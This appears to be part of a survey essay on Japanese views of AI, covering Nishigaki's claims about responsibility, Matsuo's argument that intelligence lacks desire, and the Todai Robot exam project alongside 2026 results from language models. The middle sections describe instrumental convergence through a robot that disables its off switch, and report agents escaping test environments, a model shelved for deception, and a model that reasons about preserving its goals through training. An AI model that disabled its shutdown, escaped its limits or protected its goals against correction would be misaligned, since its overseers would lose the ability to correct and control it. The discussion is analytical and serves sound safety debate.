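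The reply is most useful for Nishigaki's argument about responsibility. He considers two views of free will. On the first, everything people do results from chemical changes in the brain, so no one has free will. On the second, compatibilism, people are responsible if they could have chosen something else and are excused if they had only one option. He says an AI always has only one option because it follows its algorithm. This is too hasty, since a chess program compares many moves and would play a different one in a different position. But few people would blame the program for losing, so his conclusion that responsibility has to rest with human beings is easier to accept than his argument for it.

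Nishigaki worries that responsibility won't rest with anybody. A customer of an online adviser may not know whether the adviser is a person or an AI, and after a bad investment can claim that the AI gave the instruction. In more complicated decisions, human and machine steps mix until nobody can tell which produced the result. Nishigaki fears that the idea of responsibility could then collapse, and that people could use automatic sorting and labelling as a cover for racial discrimination. Yamamoto expects operators to use the confusion to avoid blame.

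The law can hold someone liable for harm caused by things that can't themselves be guilty. A dog's owner may have to pay for a bite, and a manufacturer for a faulty brake. If AI is heteronomous, it seems natural to hold whoever set its rules responsible. This is harder with trained networks, because the company can say that nobody wrote the rule that caused the damage and nobody could have foreseen it. These networks, which are also hard to fit into Nishigaki's definition of a machine, therefore make his warning more urgent.

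Yamamoto extends the worry to economics. John Kenneth Galbraith argued in *The Affluent Society* that advertising creates the wants that production then satisfies. AI recommendations based on browsing history may create wants more effectively than advertising does. Yamamoto argues that if shoppers can't tell how far a choice was their own, it makes less sense for economists to analyse it as the rational choice of a free individual.

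*AI Genron* ends by recommending that people build intelligence amplifiers, or "IA", instead of AI. The phrase dates back at least to 1956, when Ashby, the builder of the homeostat, published "Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier". Nishigaki uses it to mean using machines to strengthen people's power to live, and Yamamoto agrees entirely. This is a sensible rule for designers when a person does much of the work, such as a doctor who uses software to check for drug interactions. It is less clear how the rule applies when a mathematician types one prompt and receives a proof. The proof may amplify her intelligence if she studies it, but she could also publish it without studying it.

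### *AI Anthropology*

Nishigaki wrote about generative AI in the 2023 book *デジタル社会の罠* ("The Trap of Digital Society"). In *社会情報学とELSI* ("Social Informatics and Ethical, Legal and Social Issues"), Sakurai (2025) takes up that book's question of whether generative AI will become general-purpose knowledge. Nishigaki returns to the subject at length in *AI人類学* ("AI Anthropology"), published in May 2026.

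The new book keeps much of the structure of *AI Genron*. The second chapter of the older book opened with a section on brain-like computing and went on to the singularity hypothesis. According to the National Diet Library's catalogue, the new book begins with a chapter on the arrival of the brain-type computer, which goes from big data through deep learning and language models to the same hypothesis. In that month's interview, Nishigaki also held to his central claim that machines only calculate and that human thought is something else.

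The book differs from *AI Genron* in other ways. On its page for the book, Kodansha presents it as a "third way" that neither simply affirms nor simply rejects AI, for readers who can no longer live without it. It also discusses language models in their own right. In the interview, Nishigaki says he admires the technology behind them, but he calls it the height of folly to train children to use it before they have mastered language. The second chapter is about why Japan lost out in digital technology, a more practical question than most of those in *AI Genron*. The subtitle no longer mentions God and refers instead to a "super-ethics" (*chō-rinri*) for the age of generative AI.

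## Would an intelligent machine want anything?

In his 2015 book *人工知能は人間を超えるか* ("Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Human Beings?"), Matsuo expected machines to become very capable but saw no reason why they should then want to rule. On one slide of *人工知能の未来* ("The Future of Artificial Intelligence", 2015), he answers "No" to the question of whether AI will conquer humanity.

### Intelligence without life

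Matsuo explained his reasons in a November 2016 lecture to business people, *加速する人工知能の進化と産業・社会への影響* ("The Accelerating Evolution of AI and Its Effects on Industry and Society"). Intelligence, he said, is the power to solve problems once there is a purpose. Living things have purposes of their own, such as surviving, leaving descendants and helping their companions. Human beings use intelligence to achieve the purposes they have as living things. The argument, with a step from the 2015 slides, runs as follows:

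1. Intelligence solves problems, but does not supply the purpose for solving them.
2. The desires to survive and reproduce belong to life, and living things acquired them through a long process of selection.
3. AI researchers are building intelligence, not life.
4. Intelligence does not turn into life when it passes a certain level.
5. Nobody knows how to add life to a machine deliberately.
6. A machine can therefore become highly capable without wanting to rule anybody.

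None of this limits how capable a machine could be. Matsuo told the engineers that the brain works by electrical signals and chemical changes, and that if this is information processing, there is no particular reason why a program couldn't do it. He was helping to run a study group on building human-level and superhuman AI by copying the brain's overall organisation. He also thought deep learning might lead to a technology that could replace all white-collar labour.

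Matsuo doubted that one AI would create another, but he calculated what would follow if it did. If each AI builds a successor 0.9 times as good as itself, ability shrinks to almost nothing after a thousand generations. If each successor is 1.1 times as good, ability grows by a factor of about 10⁴¹, which he treated as infinite.

Matsuo thought a machine would need life as well as intelligence to take over, and he considered two ways of combining them. Researchers could start with artificial life and make it intelligent, but work on artificial life had made almost no progress. Or they could start with AI and bring it to life, which would require programming how it preserves itself, multiplies and evolves, along with instincts and desires suited to each stage of its development. Matsuo expected that the result of this second approach would not work.

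Other AI researchers have made the same argument. Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, remarked at a 2015 workshop that people seemed to confuse intelligence with traits humans got from evolution, such as the desire to survive or to dominate others. LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador later argued in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* that AI never needed to evolve, so it has no survival instinct that would lead to an impulse to dominate. Bengio has since changed his mind and now warns about AI that escapes human control.

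The strongest part of the argument is that intelligence is separate from desire, which many people who fear AI also accept. The philosopher Nick Bostrom holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Yet according to Goertzel's (2015) summary of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom thinks advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence and might have to be restricted to a small group of approved researchers. Bostrom and Matsuo disagree about whether a machine needs the desires of a living thing to become dangerous.

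### A tomato robot and its off switch

The main objection to Matsuo's conclusion is instrumental convergence, the idea that the same few things are useful for very different goals. The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro set it out in 2008, and Bostrom developed it. A machine can achieve most goals better if it stays in operation, has more resources and keeps anyone from changing its goal. It may therefore pursue these things as a means to its goal, even if it has no survival instinct.

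A tomato-picking robot, one of Matsuo's favourite examples of what Japanese industry should build, illustrates this. Suppose the robot picks 100 tomatoes an hour in an eight-hour shift, its only goal is to pick as many as possible, and there is a 25% chance the farmer will switch it off after four hours. If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect to pick 0.75 × 800 + 0.25 × 400 = 700 tomatoes. If it spends the first half hour disabling the switch, it can work for the remaining seven and a half hours and pick 750, so disabling the switch is the better plan.

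If the robot's goal were instead to count diseased plants, at 40 an hour, disabling the switch would still be the better plan. It could expect to count 300 plants, compared with 280 if it left the switch alone. The hourly rate makes no difference, because the choice is between seven expected hours of work and seven and a half. Extra resources would help the robot in a similar way. If it could spend an hour taking a second arm from the neighbour's shed and then work twice as fast, it would pick 1,400 tomatoes in an uninterrupted shift instead of 800.

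The robot does not fear being switched off or resent the farmer. Inoue makes a similar, more general point in *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence*, arguing that advanced AI agents tend to seek control over humans because humans are uncertain variables that might get in the way of their goals.

But the example depends on its assumptions. If the chance of being switched off were below 12.5%, disabling the switch would take more time than it saved. A robot with the goal of picking 300 tomatoes would finish in three hours and have no use for the extra time, unless it was unsure of its count and kept checking. The robot also has to know about the switch and be able to disable it. And its designers could change the scoring. If they credited it with 800 tomatoes whenever the farmer switched it off, leaving the switch alone would be worth 800 and disabling it only 750.

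Matsuo knew of this kind of problem. He was first author of *人工知能と倫理* ("Artificial Intelligence and Ethics", 2016), which set out the broadly agreed view of the ethics committee of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence. Almost all the committee's experts doubted that AI itself posed a risk. They said nobody had a workable way to build an AI that could improve itself, but conceded that experts had misjudged technologies before.

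The committee took accidents more seriously. It discussed an analysis by Google Brain researchers of how a designer might choose the wrong objective, so that the machine causes harmful side effects or finds an easy way to score without doing what the designer wanted. A machine might also go wrong because it has too little data, or because it tries something dangerous while learning. The committee gave Bostrom's paperclip maximiser as an example of a harmful side effect: a machine that turns even people into paperclips because its only goal is to make as many as possible. It also described research at Google DeepMind on preventing a system from learning to avoid interruption. Matsuo and colleagues found such dangers convincing even from a specialist's point of view.

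Two months later, Matsuo told his business audience that AI would not attack people, because life and intelligence are different. The two positions are consistent if "attack" means acting out of hostility or a desire for power. But the paperclip maximiser would harm people without either motive.

### Where the goals come from

Matsuo's best reply is that somebody has to give the machine its goal. The tomato robot disables its switch only because its makers told it to pick as many tomatoes as possible. Makoto Nagao, a pioneer of machine translation and a former president of Kyoto University, described AI in much the same way in slides for the communications ministry, *AIネットワーク化の本質と将来* ("The Nature and Future of AI Networking"). He wrote that designers give present-day AI its purpose, and that it comes to surpass humans only within that purpose.

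This reply rules out the film plot in which a computer decides on its own to take power. It also suggests remedies, since people can set limited goals, give weight to things besides the goal, and control what the machine can access. But a machine could still use harmful means to reach a goal that people chose. Nagao himself thought that AI systems with competing purposes might come into conflict, and that a powerful one might overrun the world.

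Matsuo's lecture includes a harmless example of a machine finding its own means to a goal. DeepMind trained a program to play Breakout, a video game in which the player bounces a ball off a bar to knock out bricks. The researchers gave it only the picture on the screen and the score, without telling it what a ball or a bar was. It improved by repeating whatever had raised its score, and eventually learned to open a passage at the side of the wall, which let it score many more points. The program had found this intermediate goal by itself while pursuing the high score that people had set as its goal.

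The example also weakens Matsuo's claim that engineers would have to program self-preservation and desire into a machine. Deep learning excited him mainly because machines had begun to learn things nobody could write down, such as what makes a wolf look like a wolf. If a network can learn that from pictures, it might also learn from rewards to protect itself, without anyone programming that instinct.

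Language models may also learn such behaviour from their training text, which was written by people, who did evolve and who often write about staying alive, winning arguments and getting promoted. A model that imitates people well can imitate those motives. This would not make it alive in Matsuo's sense, and Nishigaki would still deny that it was autonomous. But it could act on a survival motive that did not come from either of Matsuo's two ways of combining life with intelligence.

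### Agents outside their limits

According to a December 2026 Reuters account of a Bloomberg report, Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed that AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

An agent can therefore end up outside the environment its developers meant it to work in. If it finds something useful outside, it has a reason to leave, even if it doesn't care where it is. So the incidents fit the tomato robot better than they fit Matsuo's reassurance, but they don't show that the agents wanted freedom. Stronger evidence for that would be an agent that left when leaving did nothing for its task, or one that kept gaining access after finishing it.

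OpenAI also shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports" (Reuters, September 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. This bears more directly on the claim that people set the goals, because a developer has no reason to ask for a more deceptive model. Developers choose the training data and the rewards, then have to test which goals the model has learned.

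The closest case to self-preservation is a model that considered how its actions during training would shape future models. "GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior" (Apollo Research, October 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 occasionally did this without any prompting. Apollo, a safety laboratory, said the model seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted, and warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals.

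Protecting a goal from change is one of the means that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted machines would use. If Apollo's reading is right, the model was trying to serve its developers, which fits Matsuo's view that its purposes came from people. But a machine that protects what it believes its developers want may resist their attempts to correct it, and it may have misunderstood what they want. A model's written reasoning is also an imperfect record of why it acts.

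Part of the disagreement is about the word "want". In one sense, a chess program wants to protect its king, because it will find a way to do so in almost any position. In another, wanting involves feeling something, as a hungry child does. The escaped agents and Apollo's tests concern the first sense, which is all a takeover would require. Nobody has shown that GLM-5.3 or any other model would mind if its goals changed, and behavioural tests can't easily show it.

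### Matsuo and Tsujii since ChatGPT

Matsuo became one of the Japanese government's main advisers on AI. In May 2023 the government set up an AI Strategy Council, chaired by Matsuo, which that month published a provisional list of seven risks, including leaks of confidential information, more sophisticated crime, disinformation, cyberattacks, copyright infringement and unemployment. The list did not include a machine with goals of its own. This is close to what Matsuo had said in 2016, when he warned that bad people might well use AI, and that people have to decide who should give way when interests in society conflict.

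Matsuo put his name to a very different view in a preprint with Hiroshi Yamakawa, who had organised the study group on brain-like AI with him. *Life revolution scenario* says that we can't ignore the danger of humans losing their dominant position to AI that surpasses human intelligence, and also mentions the danger of humans using weapons of mass destruction. It proposes to address both by handing control of technology to a society of AI agents. Yamakawa and Matsuo call this a "digital life society" and expect it to make life sustainable.

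In 2015 Matsuo told people not to fear a takeover because nobody could give AI the properties of life. The preprint takes the loss of human dominance seriously and then recommends that digital life take charge. In *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, Yamakawa has also studied what AI would need to keep itself going in the physical world. He is the preprint's first author, so it may reflect his views more than Matsuo's. Still, someone who signs such a proposal can't think that the separation of life from intelligence settles the question of danger. The proposal also makes the AI society's goals much more important, because people could no longer correct them.

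Jun'ichi Tsujii, a computational linguist who became head of a national AI research centre in 2015, is more cautious about both the promise and the danger. In *人間中心の人工知能―再考* ("Human-Centred AI Reconsidered", 2024), he writes that AI's effects have spread faster than expected since ChatGPT. He mentions in passing a growing recognition that AI's possibilities and dangers are comparable to those of nuclear technology, but doesn't argue that AI could cause a similar catastrophe.

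The comparison fits Matsuo's distinction in one respect, because uranium is dangerous even though it doesn't want anything. It fits the agents of 2026 less well, because they can look for a way around their operators and a reactor can't.

Tsujii describes systems like ChatGPT as a passive intelligence that accepts its training text without checking whether it is true or ethically right. As evidence, he points out that people have to remove unsuitable text, filter the output, train the model to match human values and connect it to checked sources. This was a good description of the chatbots he was writing about, but it is less accurate for agents that run code and test their own work, though people still have to supply most of the safeguards.

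Tsujii worries mainly about dangers that come from the combination of AI and people. People already prefer information that confirms what they think, and software that selects news to suit them makes this worse. Someone could also deliberately use AI to strengthen such biases. He also fears that authoritarian states or huge technology companies could monopolise a technology that is hard to inspect and directly affects what people believe. Training a model on "human values" doesn't remove this danger, because some organisation has to decide which values to use.

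Tsujii doubts that simply putting humans in charge of AI is the answer, because people are biased too. He wonders whether Christianity explains why Westerners are so keen for humans to manage AI. In a Japanese-European project on conversational robots, older Japanese people often treated the robot as a partner, telling it what they had been doing and hoping for praise. Tsujii would like people and AI to correct each other's mistakes, but he still thinks people must be able to understand what an AI is doing and control it.

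## The University of Tokyo entrance exam as a test of AI

Matsuo was willing to suppose that machines would become very capable, but Arai doubted it. Her entrance-exam project at the National Institute of Informatics (NII), which began in 2011, measured how capable they were. It was called Todai Robot, after the short name of the University of Tokyo, Japan's most prestigious university.

*The impact of A.I. on education* (Arai and Matsuzaki 2014) explains that the exam has two stages. Applicants take a standardized national multiple-choice test, then a written test with proofs and essays. The national test was the Center Test until the Common Test replaced it in 2021. In June 2013, NII's newsletter gave the project's targets as a high score on the Center Test by 2016 and passing the University of Tokyo exam in 2021.

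AI researchers had split into narrow specialities since the 1980s, and NII hoped that a shared goal would bring them back together. It also wanted an objective measure of progress, comparable with human scores, to help people think about which areas of human work AI might take over. A program that couldn't match a good eighteen-year-old in 2016 didn't seem close to surpassing all of humanity, though that was only weak evidence about 2045.

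### One name for many programs

NII's candidate, Torobo-kun, was a set of separate programs from universities and companies. Each team entered whichever subjects suited its own research, and NII took the best score in each subject as Torobo-kun's. *Overview of Todai Robot Project and Evaluation Framework*, by Fujita, Kameda and colleagues, describes how the project managed the questions, the correct answers and the tools for answering them.

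In 2016 Fujitsu Laboratories and Nagoya University were among the teams working on mathematics. Shizuoka University worked on Japanese history, and the telephone company NTT worked on English with five universities. In world history, the computer-services company Nihon Unisys handled the multiple-choice paper, and a group of universities and NII researchers handled the essays. A student who learns to read well for history can use the same skill in physics, but the history program didn't help the physics program. Torobo-kun's total was therefore a sum of separate results and didn't measure general intelligence.

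The physics program answered questions by simulation. People first rewrote each question in a form that the computer could process. The program then simulated the situation and read off the answer, such as where a ball lands. NII, Fujitsu Laboratories and the software company Cybernet reported in 2016 that questions about objects in balance were awkward for this method, because the starting position is itself the answer. The team wrote a separate solver for these questions.

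The English team had trouble with things that textbooks don't teach. In one question that NII used as an example in 2014, a man hears that a friend's father is in hospital and will have an operation next week. The candidate has to choose what the man says before offering to help: that this is exactly so, that there is no problem, that he is relieved, or that it must be hard. A child would choose the last one. The program had to estimate which remark fitted, using clues such as whether a sentence was an offer or a thank-you and whether its mood was good or bad. The team collected natural conversation from film scripts and also used early language models, built from large bodies of text, which got about 80% of the sentence-completion questions right.

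### From a sentence to a formula

The mathematics program was the most ambitious of them, because it was meant to turn a question into logic and then reason its way to the answer. Matsuzaki, Iwane and colleagues (2014), in *The Most Uncreative Examinee*, give a short example, which asks for the values of *c* that give the equation *x*² + *x* + *c* = 0 two real solutions. The program deals with it in three steps:

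1. It turns the words into logic. A dictionary gives the meaning of each word and the kinds of phrase it can combine with. "Is", for example, needs a phrase on each side and means that the two are equal. The result is an instruction to find every *c* for which there are real numbers *x*₁ and *x*₂ such that *x*₁ ≠ *x*₂, *x*₁² + *x*₁ + *c* = 0 and *x*₂² + *x*₂ + *c* = 0.
2. It rewrites the formula in simpler terms. If a question mentions the distance between two points, the program substitutes the formula for distance. It continues until only polynomials, equals and inequality signs, and logical terms such as "and" and "there is" remain. The example is already in this form.
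3. It removes "there is". Logicians call this term a quantifier, and the method is quantifier elimination. The solver looks for an equivalent statement that mentions only *c*, and finds 1 − 4*c* > 0, so the answer is *c* < 1/4.

The answer is easy to check. If *c* is 0, the solutions are 0 and −1. If *c* is 1/4, the only solution is −1/2, and if *c* is 1 there are none.

Schoolchildren memorise a rule for this kind of question. *Using Machine Learning to Improve Cylindrical Algebraic Decomposition* (2018) gives the general version, that *x*² + *bx* + *c* = 0 has a real solution exactly when *b*² − 4*c* ≥ 0. The solver doesn't need this rule, because the same procedure works for any statement about real numbers built from polynomials and logical terms. The logician Alfred Tarski proved that the procedure always finishes with an answer.

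The solver can take a very long time to finish, because the computation required grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables. One mock exam problem would have required it to divide a seven-dimensional space into more than 10⁵¹ cells, which Matsuzaki, Iwane and colleagues calculated was far beyond any conceivable hardware.

The method also cannot solve some easy questions. It can find the greatest distance between two points on a circle of radius 1, but not the circle's circumference, because the answer contains π and no polynomial formula defines π. Questions with sines and cosines need a trick, such as writing *x* for sin θ and *y* for cos θ and adding the condition *x*² + *y*² = 1. *Experience with Heuristics, Benchmarks & Standards for Cylindrical Algebraic Decomposition* (2016) states that quantifier elimination can resolve more than half of University of Tokyo mathematics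 questions. The project's own researchers later surveyed the exams of seven leading universities and counted 40%.

Ordinary words caused most of the failures. One mock question began with the statement that there were two functions, *f*(*x*) = *ax* + *b* and *g*(*x*) = *x* + 1. Later conditions made *a* and *b* both equal to 1, so the two functions were the same. The program mistranslated "two" and couldn't solve the problem, but it succeeded when people translated the question for it.

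Matsuzaki, Ito and colleagues (2017), in *Semantic Parsing of Pre-university Math Problems*, measured how much of the difficulty came from language. They tested their system on 220 past exam problems that they had not used to build it, all of a kind that the solver could handle in principle. The system solved 78% of them when people wrote the formulas, but 11% when it had to start from the Japanese text. More than two-thirds of the problems contained at least one sentence that it couldn't parse, even though its dictionary had 54,902 entries. The most common reason was a familiar word used in an unfamiliar way.

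### Four statements about the Gupta dynasty

The world history program did no reasoning of this kind. In its simplest form, which NII showed in 2013, it took keywords from the question and each possible answer, searched the textbooks for the passage where those words appeared closest together, and chose the answer with the best match.

Nihon Unisys took over the subject in 2015 with a more elaborate version. NII and Nihon Unisys published a worked example from a mock exam that the company had used to develop the program. The question is about the Gupta dynasty, which ruled much of northern India from about 320 to 550, and asks which of four statements about the period is false:

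1. Its capital was Purushapura.
2. Kalidasa wrote the play *Shakuntala*.
3. The monastery of Nalanda was founded.
4. The Hephthalites, a people from Central Asia, invaded.

Three methods each divide ten points among the statements, giving fewer points to a statement that looks more likely to be false. One statement, for example, names Purushapura as the capital of the Gupta dynasty. The first method hides the name and treats the statement as a quiz question. The textbooks and Wikipedia give Pataliputra as the answer, so Purushapura looks wrong. The second method finds the most similar textbook sentence and compares the grammar of the two, which match except that the textbook has Pataliputra instead of Purushapura. The third checks how often names and dates occur near each other. Purushapura occurs near "Gupta dynasty", but not near the dynasty's dates.

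All three methods give the first statement one point, for a total of 3. Each of the others gets 9, so the program correctly chooses the first. This requires no knowledge of what a capital is, or that a play has an author.

After studying the program's mistakes, Nihon Unisys concluded that treating history as a search problem had limits, and that a better program would need broader common sense and a more nuanced understanding of Japanese.

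### How the scores work

Japanese schools report exam results as a deviation score (*hensachi*), which shows how far a candidate is above or below the average:

deviation score = 50 + 10 × (score − mean) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the candidates' scores are spread. An average candidate gets 50, and someone one standard deviation above the average gets 60.

Torobo-kun's best result came in 2016, on a mock of the University of Tokyo's mathematics paper for science applicants. It scored 80 out of 120, when the mean was 30.8 and the standard deviation about 18.8. Its deviation score was therefore 50 + 10 × (80 − 30.8) / 18.8, or 76.2. If the scores followed a bell curve, about one candidate in 230 would do better. According to NII's press release *センター試験模試 6 科目で偏差値 50 以上* (2016), the program gave complete answers to four of the six problems without human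 help and left the other two blank.

A deviation score is relative to other candidates' results, so poor answers can still earn a respectable one. On the University of Tokyo world history mock exam in the same year, Torobo-kun's deviation score was 51.8, slightly above average. It got 16 points out of 60, while the average candidate got 14.5. It did best on the questions with one-word answers, scoring 9 out of 20. It scored 3 out of 20 on the long essay of up to 540 characters, below the human average of 4.6.

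The other results were as follows. A dash means that NII reported no score.

| Deviation score | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **National test mocks** | | | | |
| English (written) | 41.0 | 50.5 | 48.4 | 50.5 |
| English (listening) | – | – | 40.5 | 36.2 |
| Japanese | 45.9 | 54.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| Mathematics I/A | 51.9 | 46.9 | 64.0 | 57.8 |
| Mathematics II/B | 47.2 | 51.9 | 65.8 | 55.5 |
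| Physics | 48.3 | 49.0 | 46.5 | 59.0 |
| Japanese history | 56.1 | 48.2 | 54.8 | 52.9 |
| World history | 55.2 | 56.1 | 66.5 | 66.3 |
| Overall | 45.1 | 47.3 | 57.8 | 57.1 |
| **University of Tokyo mocks** | | | | |
| Mathematics (humanities) | 59.4 | 54.1 | 59.2 | 68.1 |
| Mathematics (science) | 61.2 | 55.7 | 44.3 | 76.2 |
| World history | – | – | 54.1 | 51.8 |

Torobo-kun's overall scores rose slowly for two years, jumped in 2015 and then levelled off. Part of the jump came from a change of mock exam. In 2013 and 2014 Torobo-kun took one from the cram school Yoyogi Seminar, and in 2015 it switched to one from the education company Benesse. A different set of candidates sat the Benesse mock, so the same ability could produce a different deviation score. The raw mark in world history did rise, from 52 to 76 out of 100, when Nihon Unisys joined.

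Many of the scores also depended on human help. People rewrote the questions for the 2015 and 2016 physics tests. In the 2016 national mathematics papers, researchers added missing dictionary entries and settled some ambiguities by hand. Without that help, the program would have got 43 marks on each paper instead of 70 and 59, and its deviation scores would have fallen to about 44 and 48. The 2015 results for the University of Tokyo mathematics mocks assume full marks for the working. If examiners had counted only the final answers, the science score would have been 35.1.

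The score of 76.2 is more impressive than the earlier mathematics results because the program did everything itself, from the text of the question to the written answer. NII's *東大２次模試の数学で偏差値 76.2を記録！* (2016) attributes the improvement to a larger dictionary, better analysis of how sentences relate to each other, and a way to handle common types of trigonometry question. Six problems are a small sample, though, and the 2017 study suggests that the program could not have done this well on a wide range of papers. Still, four complete answers out of six can hardly have been pure luck, since a program with an 11% chance on each problem would do that well only about once in 500 papers. The mock exam may have suited the program, or the version that took it may have been better than the one in the study.

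### The decision to stop

By 2016 Torobo-kun had partly met its first target. Its overall score of 57.1 would have put it in roughly the top quarter of candidates. Benesse gave it at least an 80% chance of admission to one or more courses at 535 of Japan's 756 universities; 512 of the 535 were private.

The software was still far from passing the University of Tokyo entrance exam. The university admits about 3,000 students a year, and more than half a million people took the Center Test. If those 3,000 were the top scorers among the half-million, the lowest of them would have a deviation score of about 75. In November 2016 Arai announced that the project would stop trying to pass the exam. She did not expect more data or faster computers to be enough, because she thought the software did not understand what it read.

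Some of the teams kept working on their own subjects. In November 2019 NTT announced that its English program, developed with the project's partners, had scored 185 out of 200 on the written English paper of that year's Center Test, a deviation score of 64.1. The 2016 program had scored 95 on its mock test. Since then, researchers elsewhere had developed neural networks that learned from very large amounts of ordinary text before being trained for a particular task, and NTT adapted such networks to the exam. They were closely related to the models that later powered ChatGPT. Within three years of the decision to stop, they had raised the score in English, one of Torobo-kun's weak subjects, to well above the average.

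### Language models take the exam

The Tokyo company LifePrompt has tested language models on the university's actual entrance exams. ChatGPT failed in 2024. Kyodo News' *In Japan, ChatGPT tops 2 universities' entrance exams* refers to its "failure to pass all" of the exams that year, which could mean it failed every exam or only some. Gizchina's *ChatGPT Just Outscored Every Human at Tokyo and Kyoto University Entrance Exams* (2026) identifies the model as GPT-4 and reports that it scored below the passing mark. According to Academic Jobs' *ChatGPT Outperforms Top Students in University of Tokyo and Kyoto University*, OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, passed narrowly in 2025.

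By January 2026 the national test was no longer very difficult for AI. GMT8 Press' *Participating in the Japanese college entrance exam and achieving good results* (2026) reports that LifePrompt and the newspaper Nikkei gave models the Common Test held on 17 and 18 January. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 97% across 15 subjects, with full marks in nine, including mathematics and chemistry, according to bne IntelliNews' *ChatGPT breezes through Japan's university entrance exams* (2026). Its lowest score was 90%, in Japanese (Library Learning Space, 2026). Torobo-kun had scored 55% overall and 48% in Japanese on its 2016 mock exam.

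The university's own papers followed in late February. LifePrompt worked with the cram school Kawaijuku and tested three models, Claude Opus 4.5 from Anthropic, Gemini 3 Pro Preview from Google and again GPT-5.2 Thinking, as Asia Business Daily's *AI Models Take University of Tokyo Exam... Surpass Top Human Scores* reports. Asia News Network's *ChatGPT 'passes' U. of Tokyo's entrance exam with top score* (2026) explains that the test covered both the Common Test and the university's own humanities and science exams. Tokyo Weekender gives the totals for GPT-5.2:

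| | GPT-5.2 Thinking | Best successful human applicant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Science | 503 out of 550 | 453 |
| Humanities | 452 out of 550 | 434 |

The science comparison uses Natural Sciences III, which leads to medicine and is the country's hardest course to enter. The model got full marks in mathematics. Its lead in the humanities was much smaller, at 18 points.

Nagase, which operates the cram school Toshin, ran a separate test and described its method in more detail. According to Nagase's *2026 年東大二次試験、最新ＡＩが理三合格レベルを突破、９割に迫る。* (2026), its staff gave the written exam to Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 on 25 and 26 February, the days of the exam. They entered the questions as text and the diagrams as images. Toshin's teachers wrote model answers and a marking scheme the same day, and gave part marks for incomplete answers.

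All three models scored above 80% in both the humanities and the sciences, while applicants usually need about 60% across the two stages for admission. Claude came first, with nearly 90%, followed by Gemini and GPT. All three got full marks on the humanities mathematics paper. They finished the history papers in a minute or two and mathematics in less than 20 minutes.

The models still had trouble with information in diagrams. When one question asked for a drawing of a region on a plane, Claude worked out the equations but could not draw it. In Japanese history, candidates have to read old documents and explain, in a historian's terms, what they show about the period, but the models tended just to summarise them.

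Neither test used the university's examiners, and both companies sell AI products, so they benefit from impressive results. Part marks for essays also depend on the marker's judgement. But separate tests involving two rival cram schools led to the same conclusion, and the models passed by much more than generous marking could explain. The models' ranking is less certain. Nagase put Claude first, while Asia Business Daily credits only the OpenAI and Google models with beating the best human score in Natural Sciences III. Nagase used a newer version of Claude, and marking a few essays differently could also change the order.

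These results refute the forecast that AI could not pass the exam. They don't show that the project was wrong to abandon its 2021 deadline, since a much more advanced model still failed three years after the deadline. In 2016 Arai correctly judged that her teams' methods would not be enough to pass, but she wrongly assumed that other AI methods had the same limits.

How the models passed matters as much as their scores. The Todai Robot project needed a different program for each subject and tens of thousands of handwritten dictionary entries for mathematics alone. In 2026 a single model answered questions on calculus, chemistry, English and medieval Japan without anyone translating them into logic. This is far stronger evidence of general ability than Torobo-kun's total score could have been.

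### Whether the models had seen the questions

A high score would mean little if a model had memorised the answers. Testers call this contamination, and it is a serious problem with old exams such as the 2016 paper, because companies train their models on text from the internet, where past papers and sample answers are easy to find.

Training on the questions is a much smaller problem with a new exam. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, so the model could not have learned from questions that candidates first saw in February 2026. A model with internet access could still look up answers posted after the exam, so Nagase ran its test as soon as each exam ended.

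However, the models' training data certainly included similar questions. The University of Tokyo sets the same kinds of problems every year, and cram schools publish worked solutions to all of them. A model may have trained on decades of these, along with similar exams from many other countries.

The project's mathematics program, working from the original text, solved 28% of the problems that the researchers had used to develop it and 11% of new ones. When people wrote the formulas, it solved 75% of the familiar problems and 78% of the new ones. The researchers had built the dictionary around the wording of the familiar problems, so familiarity helped with the language but not the algebra. Language models learn from vastly more text and may not have the same weakness, but their scores on a familiar type of question may overstate how well they would do on an unfamiliar one.

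Practice on old exams is irrelevant if the question is only whether AI can pass. Human applicants also spend years on past papers, often at the same cram schools that marked the models' answers, and this doesn't disqualify them. But practice matters a great deal if the exam is meant to show how well a model would cope with something new. The weaknesses Nagase found were all in diagrams, drawing and historical documents, where having read many model answers helps least. However, the open mathematical problems that AI solved later in 2026 had no model answers, so practice on old exams can't fully explain its success in mathematics.

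### Passing and understanding

People normally take a good exam result as a sign that a student understands the subject. This is reasonable because a student has few other ways to do well. Nobody can memorise every textbook and count how often each pair of names appears on the same page.

Torobo-kun beat about 95% of the candidates on a national mock exam in world history. Its builders knew exactly how it worked and did not believe that it understood history. The project therefore showed that a machine can do well on a multiple-choice exam without understanding the subject. This is a good reason not to infer understanding from the language models' 97% on the Common Test.

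The written papers are better evidence of understanding. Counting which names go together doesn't produce a proof or an essay, and the separate program that other researchers entered for Torobo-kun's history essays got only 3 marks out of 20 on the long one. A candidate has to choose what is relevant, put it in order and connect it. The 2026 models did this well enough to outscore every successful applicant, so if they were also using a shortcut, it works for nearly everything the university asks. Whether it should still be called a shortcut depends partly on what "understand" means.

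Examiners could learn more from follow-up questions than from another set of exam papers. They could change one condition in a problem and ask which steps of the proof still hold, or give the model a historical document that contradicts the usual account. Torobo-kun's history program could not have answered such questions, because it could only choose between given statements. A language model can answer them, but no exam could persuade an examiner who thinks that a machine can only manipulate words, because that examiner would regard these answers as word manipulation as well.

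## Arai's argument that computers do not understand meaning

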